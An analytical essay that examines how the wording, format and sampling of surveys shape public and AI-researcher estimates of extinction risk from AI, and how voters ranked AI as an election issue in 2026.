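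People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when asked only whether they agree or disagree, especially if they have no firm opinion. Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, and randomized which version came first. Support was 58% and opposition 22%, while the neutral share rose from 12% to 18%. Asking about support instead of agreement therefore barely changed the share of positive answers. This doesn't rule out a bias towards agreement, because someone who says yes to everything would say yes to both versions. A better test would give half the sample a statement that preventing extinction from AI should *not* be a priority.

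In the same survey, people estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the average was 26%. About 13% of people answered exactly zero.

These results are consistent with 59% agreement. For example, ten people might give the chances as 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 85%. The most common answer is 1%, though only two people give it. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, and a few very high answers raise the average to 26%. If everyone who answers 10% or above agrees with the statement, six out of ten agree.

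People with much lower estimates can also agree with the statement. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and many people would think that worth a global effort. The statement is about what governments should prioritize, so agreeing with it doesn't imply any particular probability.

People who disagree with the CAIS statement don't necessarily think AI is safe. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of people to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, which 36% gave. Many were reacting to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms, and 22% said it was not a threat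 yet. Some of the people who objected might have agreed with a statement that left out the comparison.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people attending an event at Harvard University rated their agreement with the statement on a five-point scale. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. This outcome is broader than the one Rethink Priorities asked about, and the question had no deadline, so people should give higher probabilities even if they hold the same beliefs. They then rated their confidence in that estimate on a scale with "pure guess" at the bottom. National polls rarely include such a question, although it would help to separate settled beliefs from numbers invented on the spot.

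### Percentages and odds

People's probability estimates depend heavily on the answer format. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities used a scale of words and estimated that 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". Two months later, it asked for a percentage, and only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. The second question covered a longer period, up to 2100, but some people who would say "not at all likely" probably write "1%" when asked for a number.

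A far larger effect appeared in a survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. When respondents answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

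An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The follow-up changed the examples as well as switching to odds, so some of the effect may come from the examples, several of which were very rare events. Percentages have the opposite problem, because they encourage people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, and anyone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001%.

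Neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a dependable measure of what these graduates believed. Most people have probably never estimated the chance of human extinction, so their answers depend on how the question is asked. Median estimates from the public, including Rethink Priorities' 15%, are therefore much less informative than they look. AI researchers' estimates also change with the wording, even though researchers have usually thought about the subject before.

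### Naming the danger

Mentioning a particular danger can make people more concerned. YouGov's April 2023 poll first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without listing any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity is worried about humanity ending. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Nuclear war is easier to picture than "the end of the human race", which may explain the higher figure.

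The increase for AI was small, from 43% to 46%. The same pattern appeared in 2026, when YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that a technology would end humanity and, a month later, that 45% were concerned that AI would. Since AI is a technology, the second figure should be no higher than the first. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so naming AI may have had no effect.

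Unprompted questions avoid this problem. When Rethink Priorities asked Britons to list three likely causes of extinction, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% named AI or robots. A year earlier, 17% had picked AI or robots from YouGov's list.

The effect of the list on AI is larger than those figures suggest. Most people gave Rethink Priorities three answers but chose only about two from YouGov's list, so every cause should have scored lower in the YouGov poll. Climate change did, at 38% compared with 58%, but AI scored higher. AI's share of all answers was roughly 3% without a list and 8% or 9% with one.

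Rethink Priorities offered two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In its American poll of April 2023, Rethink Priorities had looked for signs of such embarrassment by asking people to guess what share of others thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People may have hidden their own views a little or overestimated other people's worry, but there was no sign of a large group hiding this belief.

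The Existential Risk Observatory has used an unprompted question for longer. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers among three possible causes of extinction, but not if they write only "technology". The share of Americans counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 people in each survey, the last increase is larger than chance would normally produce.

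The survey's author called this "a rough measurement method" and said the 24% was not very meaningful by itself. Some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. The author was more confident in the upward trend and concluded that an appreciable minority now worries about extinction from AI. As with other repeated opt-in polls, the trend is better evidence than any single result, although the people who use Prolific may also have changed over that time.

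A commenter objected that people can know about the danger from AI and still leave it out because they think three other causes of extinction are more likely. Listing AI also doesn't show how likely they think it is, since someone who thinks extinction of any kind is nearly impossible can still name three causes. The author accepted both points but doubted that they made much difference. The Observatory had also asked for probabilities, and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

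These figures help estimate an audience because they measure how many people connect AI with extinction on their own. About a quarter of Americans may do so, which is far below 73% but still tens of millions of people. A channel about extinction has to explain its subject to everyone else first.

### Experiments with random assignment

In 2023 YouGov tested whether mentioning prominent supporters makes people more likely to back a pause in AI development. Just after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, it had told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". In that poll 69% supported a pause. Critics suspected that the endorsement had pushed people towards yes, so YouGov divided its next sample at random among three versions:

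- a plain question about a six-month pause, which 57% supported and 22% opposed
- the original question with the technology leaders' warning, which 61% supported and 19% opposed
- the original question plus critics' arguments that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, which 60% supported and 20% opposed

The endorsement added four points and the counterarguments removed one. With about 330 people per version, any difference below roughly eight points could be due to chance, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but not a modest one.

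The original wording got 69% in one YouGov poll and 61% in the next, only days later. That 8-point difference is twice the effect of the endorsement. The later poll covered only citizens, asked other questions first and took place when the letter was less new. Anyone who had compared the original wording in the first poll with the plain wording in the second would have found a 12-point gap, and could have wrongly attributed all of it to the endorsement.

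YouGov changed its question about concern at the same time. It moved the question ahead of the one on the pause, listed AI with eight other causes of extinction, and let people say first that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share who were concerned stayed at 46%. YouGov did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions, and the effects of the changes could have cancelled each other out, but the result suggests that the 46% didn't depend on one alarming sentence earlier in the survey.

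The Centre for the Governance of AI tested whether the name of the technology changed people's answers. Each respondent saw one of three statements, which said that AI, robots, or both "require careful management". Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for each of the other two. With more than 650 people per version, a difference that small could easily be chance. A large majority agreed whichever version they saw, probably because careful management is hard to oppose. A statement that divided people more evenly would have been a better test.

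The style of a description seems to matter less than its content. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned them different texts about AI to read. Some texts described how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do", while others gave the same information in mechanical terms. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including one about whether humans might lose control of AI. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 responses.

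The human-like language had little or no effect, judging by Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the idea of no effect with how well they fit the idea of some effect. A separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI.

These people answered immediately after reading the warnings, when the purpose of the study may have been obvious, so the change may not have lasted. But Hou and colleagues show that a few pages of argument can shift people's answers within an hour. YouGov's single sentence about technology leaders had no clear effect, perhaps because it contained little argument or because many respondents had already heard about the letter.

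### Checking a headline

Landymore's article about the Politico poll carried the headline "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI." Six questions show how much of that headline the poll supports.

1. What did people have to report? They judged the size of a risk. When YouGov gave Americans a list of feelings about advances in AI in spring 2026, and let them choose as many as they liked, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared".
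2. How strong was the claim, and did it have a deadline? The claim was that AI *could* destroy humanity. The Express Tribune describes it as a risk of "eventually" doing so, which would include people thinking of the distant future.
3. Which answers make up the majority? Without the 26% who chose a moderate risk, the 63% falls to 37%.
4. Did the question name the danger? It did, so the result doesn't show how many people would have thought of extinction themselves.
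5. Who answered, and when? An online sample of adults did, during a week of heavy news coverage about the danger.
6. Does the headline claim a change? "Now" implies that Americans were less frightened before, which a single poll can't show.

A headline that fits the answers would be "More than a third of Americans see a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity".

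## Reading surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers seem to have grown warier of the speed of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In a 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current pace. The two surveys used different questions and different groups of researchers, which may account for some of the apparent change.

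The 2023 survey is still the usual reference for the chance of extinction. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the same extinction question and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

### How AI Impacts ran its survey

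Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded in October 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also offered $50, because people offered the money in a pilot had responded much more often than those who weren't.

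The team wrote to everyone it could reach instead of drawing a sample, so the main uncertainty is about the 85% who didn't respond.

Each researcher then received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

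Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about how "high-level machine intelligence" would affect humanity in the long run. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines would exist one day, respondents divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of extremely bad.

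| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

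On average, researchers gave higher answers to the question about losing control of AI than to the general question about extinction. Their answers about control should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. As a group, researchers seem to have made the same mistake that YouGov's respondents made about nuclear weapons.

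Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be due to chance. Researchers who see a danger apparently place it within the next 100 years.

### What a 5% median means

A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. People often mistake the 5% for the share of researchers who expect extinction.

Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%, with five answers before it and five after. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 16.2%. The two highest answers make up two-thirds of that total. Without them, the mean would drop to 6.4%, while the median would stay at 5%.

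Only one of these eleven people thinks extinction is more likely than not, but seven put the chance at 5% or higher. Answers to the real survey followed a similar pattern. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. On the broader question about machine intelligence, one in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance, so at most about one in ten thought them more likely than not.

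The median better describes a typical researcher's view. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried researchers are, which matters to anyone who wants to combine all the guesses into one.

A prediction of how many experts will hold a view can be mistaken for the probability that the view is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. The institute changed the wording in November 2025 after a critic objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

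A researcher who gives extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance may still be an optimist overall. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Researchers didn't share the large rise in public concern that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Over the same period, their mean estimate barely changed on the general extinction question (from 15.7% to 16.2%) or the one about control (from 20.5% to 19.4%). Their mean for extremely bad outcomes on the broader question fell from 14% to 9%. Only about 150 people answered each extinction question in 2022, so a modest change in either direction could have gone undetected.

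### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions presuppose the danger they are supposed to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes this objection and critics' broader concern that speculation about the distant future draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and violations of privacy.

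The objection applies most to the broader question, because researchers answering it had to assume that machines would outperform people at everything, and those who doubt this will ever happen had no way to say so. The three direct questions contained no such assumption. Yet the broader question produced the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers.

But all four did name extinction, and naming an outcome can make it seem more likely. AI Impacts responds to worries about framing by noting that differently worded questions gave similar medians, 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the median doesn't depend on one particular phrase, but weaker evidence against Dietterich's argument, because no version left researchers to bring up extinction themselves.

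Wording affects researchers' other forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation could be automated, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

College graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment gave vastly lower estimates when they answered in odds instead of percentages, so a researcher's "5%" might also stand for something much smaller. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely because someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If people usually lowered their estimates after comparing extinction with other rare events, these researchers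 should have given lower ones.

That is a reasonable defence of what the researchers meant, but it does not show that they are right. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts have no known skill at forecasting. AI Impacts makes the more limited claim that the results disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI takes the risk seriously.

A headline about a "5% chance of human extinction" also overstates what the researchers said, because the direct questions covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Some researchers wrote in comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how the 5% divides between extinction and disempowerment.

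### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the estimates are too high. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think this bias is small. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Specialists in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, were probably more willing to take part. But only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

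The most persuasive check concerns people who had given those effects little or very little thought. Their median estimate was also 5%.

This protects the median better than the mean. Suppose 10% of respondents were safety specialists whose average answer was 40%, but such specialists make up only 2% of the field. Correcting for their overrepresentation would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 14%. The error would be noticeable but wouldn't change the general picture.

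Checks on the researchers who responded can't establish what the others think. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. These biases push the results in different directions, and neither group looks underrepresented enough to have produced the 5% median.

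### The University College London survey

Few researchers choose extinction when asked to name their single greatest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey, run in the summer of 2024, of people who had written AI papers. The UCL team selected 99,516 authors at random from an online repository of research papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. These authors included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, as well as people who develop it.

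One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) was less common than hype about AI (5.1%).

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. Worries about whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control were in a separate category, alignment and control, with 4.0%. "Advanced AI" had 2.0% and disempowerment 1.0%. Together the four categories cover at most 10.4% of answers, because one answer could be placed in up to three categories. Combining related categories would raise the figures for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.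 Even at 10.4%, dangers from advanced AI itself were mentioned much less often than concerns about how people might use AI.

The result is compatible with AI Impacts' 5% median because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked every respondent for a probability of extinction, including people who would never have raised the subject, while UCL asked respondents for one worry. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, and can easily be more worried about fake news, which already exists. The public also mentions extinction from AI far less often when pollsters don't name it.

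In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. Of those researchers, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 71% for economic inequality and at least that high for several other familiar problems. If the researchers could have chosen only one worry, many would probably have chosen one of these.

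Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account of the survey by the UCL team, gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". The data support only the narrower conclusion that extinction is seldom researchers' greatest worry, because someone who worries most about misinformation may also be concerned about extinction.

The UCL team and AI Impacts also disagree about whose survey was better. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures can be derived from the survey's own counts. Of the 99,516 people contacted, 7,595 began (7.6%), 5,318 finished (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). AI Impacts reports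 a 15% response rate for its own survey, counting everyone who answered any question, and 14% reached the last question. By either measure, its response rate was at least about twice as high as the UCL survey's.

UCL offered its respondents no payment, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the sample was probably self-selected to some degree. But the true figure would have to be many times higher than 3% for extinction to be a leading worry.

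### Estimates from people who study the danger

AI safety researchers give much higher estimates than researchers in general. In February 2026, a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a mean estimate of 34% for existential risk from AI and a median of 25%, five times the median in the AI Impacts survey. The mean is also proportionally closer to the median than in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that high estimates came from much of the group and not just a few outliers.

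People usually choose this work because they think the danger is serious, so their estimates don't represent the views of the whole field. They may still know the arguments better than anyone else. Both points apply to most specialists in a risk, and a survey can't show how much of the difference between their estimates and the rest of the field's comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

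Surveys of other groups show how much results can depend on who responds. Many participants in a forecasting exercise described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, whereas 38% of the AI Impacts respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among audience members before a Harvard event on AI risk.

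National security professionals were less alarmed about mass deaths. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million or more people by 2050. Yet a third expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Some evidently think that humans could lose control of AI without that many people dying.

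Severin Field looked for the source of such disagreements in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Among well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

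Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may go and read the arguments. Field surveyed everyone at one point in time, so the data can't separate these explanations. In AI Impacts' results, people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the full sample, which also suggests that familiarity has a limited effect on estimates. Both findings could hold, since knowing AI safety concepts isn't the same as having thought about AI's effects on society, and 111 people are a small group to generalise from.

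Expectations about the technology also seem to matter. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters thought a global AI catastrophe was roughly five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Two people can accept the same argument about dangerous AI and still give very different estimates of the risk because one of them doesn't expect such AI to be built.

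### Researchers compared with the public

Researchers are much more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits. O’Donovan and colleagues repeated questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had asked the public in 2023:

| Answer | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh the risks or balance them | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
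| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The researchers lived in 92 countries, so the comparison is rough, but those in Britain didn't differ much from the others on any major issue.

The public and the researchers agreed more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The next most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less contact between people among the researchers.

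A researcher who sees great benefits may see great risks too. O’Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, which found that 41% expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A question that makes people choose between concern and excitement, or between good and harm, hides this combination and can make researchers look complacent when many are both worried and hopeful.

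Researchers also tend to think other people's fears are poorly informed. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A majority in the same survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Many researchers must therefore believe that the danger is real but most people worry about it for the wrong reasons.

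When asked for a number, the public gives extinction a higher chance than researchers do. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that American adults gave a median of 15% and a mean of 26% for extinction by 2100. Four months later, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the next 100 years and got a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The researchers' answers were lower even though their question covered a longer period and included disempowerment.

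The order is reversed for a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, and most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks or failures of critical infrastructure. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 70%. The public gave 35%.

Experts consider a serious accident likely (median 62%) and extinction improbable (median 5%). The public's answers, 35% and 15%, are much closer together. These figures come from different surveys, years and groups of experts, so the exact ratios aren't reliable. But they are consistent with many people having a general sense that AI is dangerous without having formed separate opinions about how likely each kind of disaster is.

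## Measuring priority as well as concern

In polls from the spring and summer of 2026, between 2% and 6% of American voters chose AI as one of the leading issues, though far more said it worried them.

The size of that gap depends partly on how pollsters measure salience, because the same public can appear to rank AI very low or fairly high depending on the question.

### What each kind of question measures

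Some pollsters let people name issues in their own words. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five important problems for the government to work on. The answers to an open question like this reflect what is already on people's minds, so they exaggerate whatever has been in the news that week and miss issues that people take seriously but haven't thought about lately. The pollster also has to sort the answers into categories, and "robots taking our jobs" could count as either AI or employment. People are more likely to mention less prominent issues when they can give five answers instead of one.

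Other pollsters provide a list. The *June 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026) from Echelon Insights, an American polling firm, asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country and then the second biggest. This forces people to set priorities, but they are unlikely to name an issue that isn't listed. AI was not on the list in the firm's *October 2025 Voter Omnibus* (2025), so anyone who considered it the biggest issue had to pick "something else" and write it in. Only 5% picked "something else" first or second, for any reason.

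Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026) used the same question with AI added to the list. 4% chose AI, but "something else" stayed at 5%. If many people had been writing in AI the year before, "something else" should have fallen. Most of those who chose AI would probably have chosen another listed issue if AI had been missing.

Lists can also hide concern about AI under other headings. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may choose "jobs and the economy", and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices may choose "cost of living". The word "today" also affects answers, because a voter who expects AI to become dangerous in 2040 can sensibly say that the biggest issue today is the price of food.

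When voters can choose only two issues, the results don't show how much they care about the issue they would rank third. In July, 2% of voters chose abortion and 2% chose gun rights, both fewer than chose AI, but that doesn't mean Americans don't care about abortion.

Ratings avoid that problem because respondents judge each issue separately. Gallup (2018) asked voters how important each of several issues would be to their vote for Congress, on a four-point scale from "extremely important" to "not that important". But respondents can rate every issue as important, and many do. In that survey, 80% rated healthcare extremely or very important, and roughly half gave those ratings to the two lowest-rated issues, climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

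The same tendency may have helped produce AP-NORC's September finding that eight in ten people consider it important to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Human control was clearly more popular than those goals, but AP-NORC asked only about goals for AI, so the result can't show that human control matters more to people than concerns outside AI, such as their rent.

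A pollster can also ask how much people worry in everyday life. When Rethink Priorities asked American adults this about AI in 2023, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. Of these measures, this one is probably the closest to the interest that would lead someone to look for a podcast about AI. But it can miss people who consider a problem serious but rarely think about it.

Rethink Priorities also had no comparable figures for other issues. The finding that 72% of Americans seldom worry about AI would be ordinary if just as many seldom worry about nuclear war. The finding is also more than three years old, and Rethink Priorities warned at the time that news coverage could change it. In August 2026, half of Americans told Rutgers University that they were worried about AI, but they were describing how they felt, not how much they worried from day to day, so the two results don't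 establish a trend.

### The voters who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

Few polls report both how likely people think extinction from AI is and how high they rank AI as an issue. The Argument, an American magazine, did so in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In a discussion of the results, Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and two colleagues reported that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

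Those three figures are enough to fill in the rest by subtraction:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other voters | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 2% of voters, or 60 people in the sample, both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and put AI in their top two issues. They make up about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among all other voters, 4 out of 73, or between 5% and 6%, put AI in their top two. People who expected AI to end humanity were therefore only slightly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

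If the two answers were unrelated, 27% of the 6% who ranked AI highly would also think extinction likely. That comes to 1.6% of all voters, close to the 2% in the poll.

Rounding makes this comparison uncertain, because the true overlap could be from about 1% to 3% of voters. If it were 3%, about 11% of voters who thought extinction likely would have AI among their top two issues, compared with about 4% of other voters. That would be a real connection, but nearly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely would still have ranked two other issues higher.

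The table also shows that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not call extinction likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, data centres, children or something else, so a future rise in AI's ranking might not mean more interest in extinction.

The headline on the discussion claims that 25% of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". The poll shows only that they ranked two other issues above AI. Some may have put AI third, and others may think extinction is too far off to affect how they vote. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the two colleagues, offered the milder explanation that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives.

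The United States has well over 150 million registered voters, so 2% means more than three million people may both expect extinction and put AI among their top issues. That is a large group compared with the audience of a show like Doom Debates, although the pollsters didn't ask whether any of them wanted to watch one.

### AI's rank before and after September 2026

The September warnings made AI's dangers a major news story shortly before the midterm elections. If they also changed voters' priorities, AI should have moved up the rankings in October and November.

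Most of the earlier figures come from lists. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield* (2026) surveyed likely voters in closely contested congressional districts in May, and Echelon Insights and Puck followed in June and July. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives October results from AP-NORC and Gallup.

| Date | Question and pollster | AI | Another issue, for comparison |
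|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 May | Chosen from a list, 1,500 likely voters in contested districts (Navigator Research) | 2% | Conflict with Iran, 6% |
| June | Biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country (Echelon Insights) | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| July | Biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country (Puck) | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for their vote, 1,119 adults (AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes) | 35% | Economy, 85% |
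| 1–19 October | Extremely important to their vote, registered voters (Gallup, reported by EconoTimes) | 30%, for data-centre construction | Situation in Iran, 47% |

AI's 4% in July and 35% in October are not directly comparable, because the polls asked different types of question. Puck's respondents could choose only two issues, while AP-NORC's could choose many more. The five AP-NORC results that EconoTimes gives (for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI) add up to 337%. This means that people counted, on average, more than three of those five issues as among the most important, so 35% was a low score. AI came last of the five, behind the Iran war at 64%.

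Gallup's 30% figure is for data-centre construction, which covers only part of what worries people about AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in the same survey.

Economic issues also led the Pew Research Center's ratings, both before and after the warnings. In April, Pew asked 5,103 adults how big a problem various issues were for the country. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) reports that economic problems dominated the answers, and that growing shares saw the cost of health care and the budget deficit as very big problems. Between 28 September and 4 October, Pew asked registered voters about the midterms. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% called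 the economy very important to their vote, compared with 73% for the future of democracy, 68% for health care and 57% for foreign policy.

On election day, the Associated Press ran a much larger survey of voters, which reached about 80,000 people in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

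Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) asked voters after the election what the new Congress's highest priorities should be. Their answers included bringing down costs (86%), ending the Iran war (71%) and restraining ICE, the immigration enforcement agency (55%). Voters most often attributed the Republican defeat to the cost of living, gas prices and the war.

AI clearly did not become a leading election issue after September, though a smaller rise is possible. If the share choosing AI from Echelon's list had doubled from 4% to 8%, AI would still have been far behind the cost of living, and neither the October ratings nor the election-day results would have shown the change.

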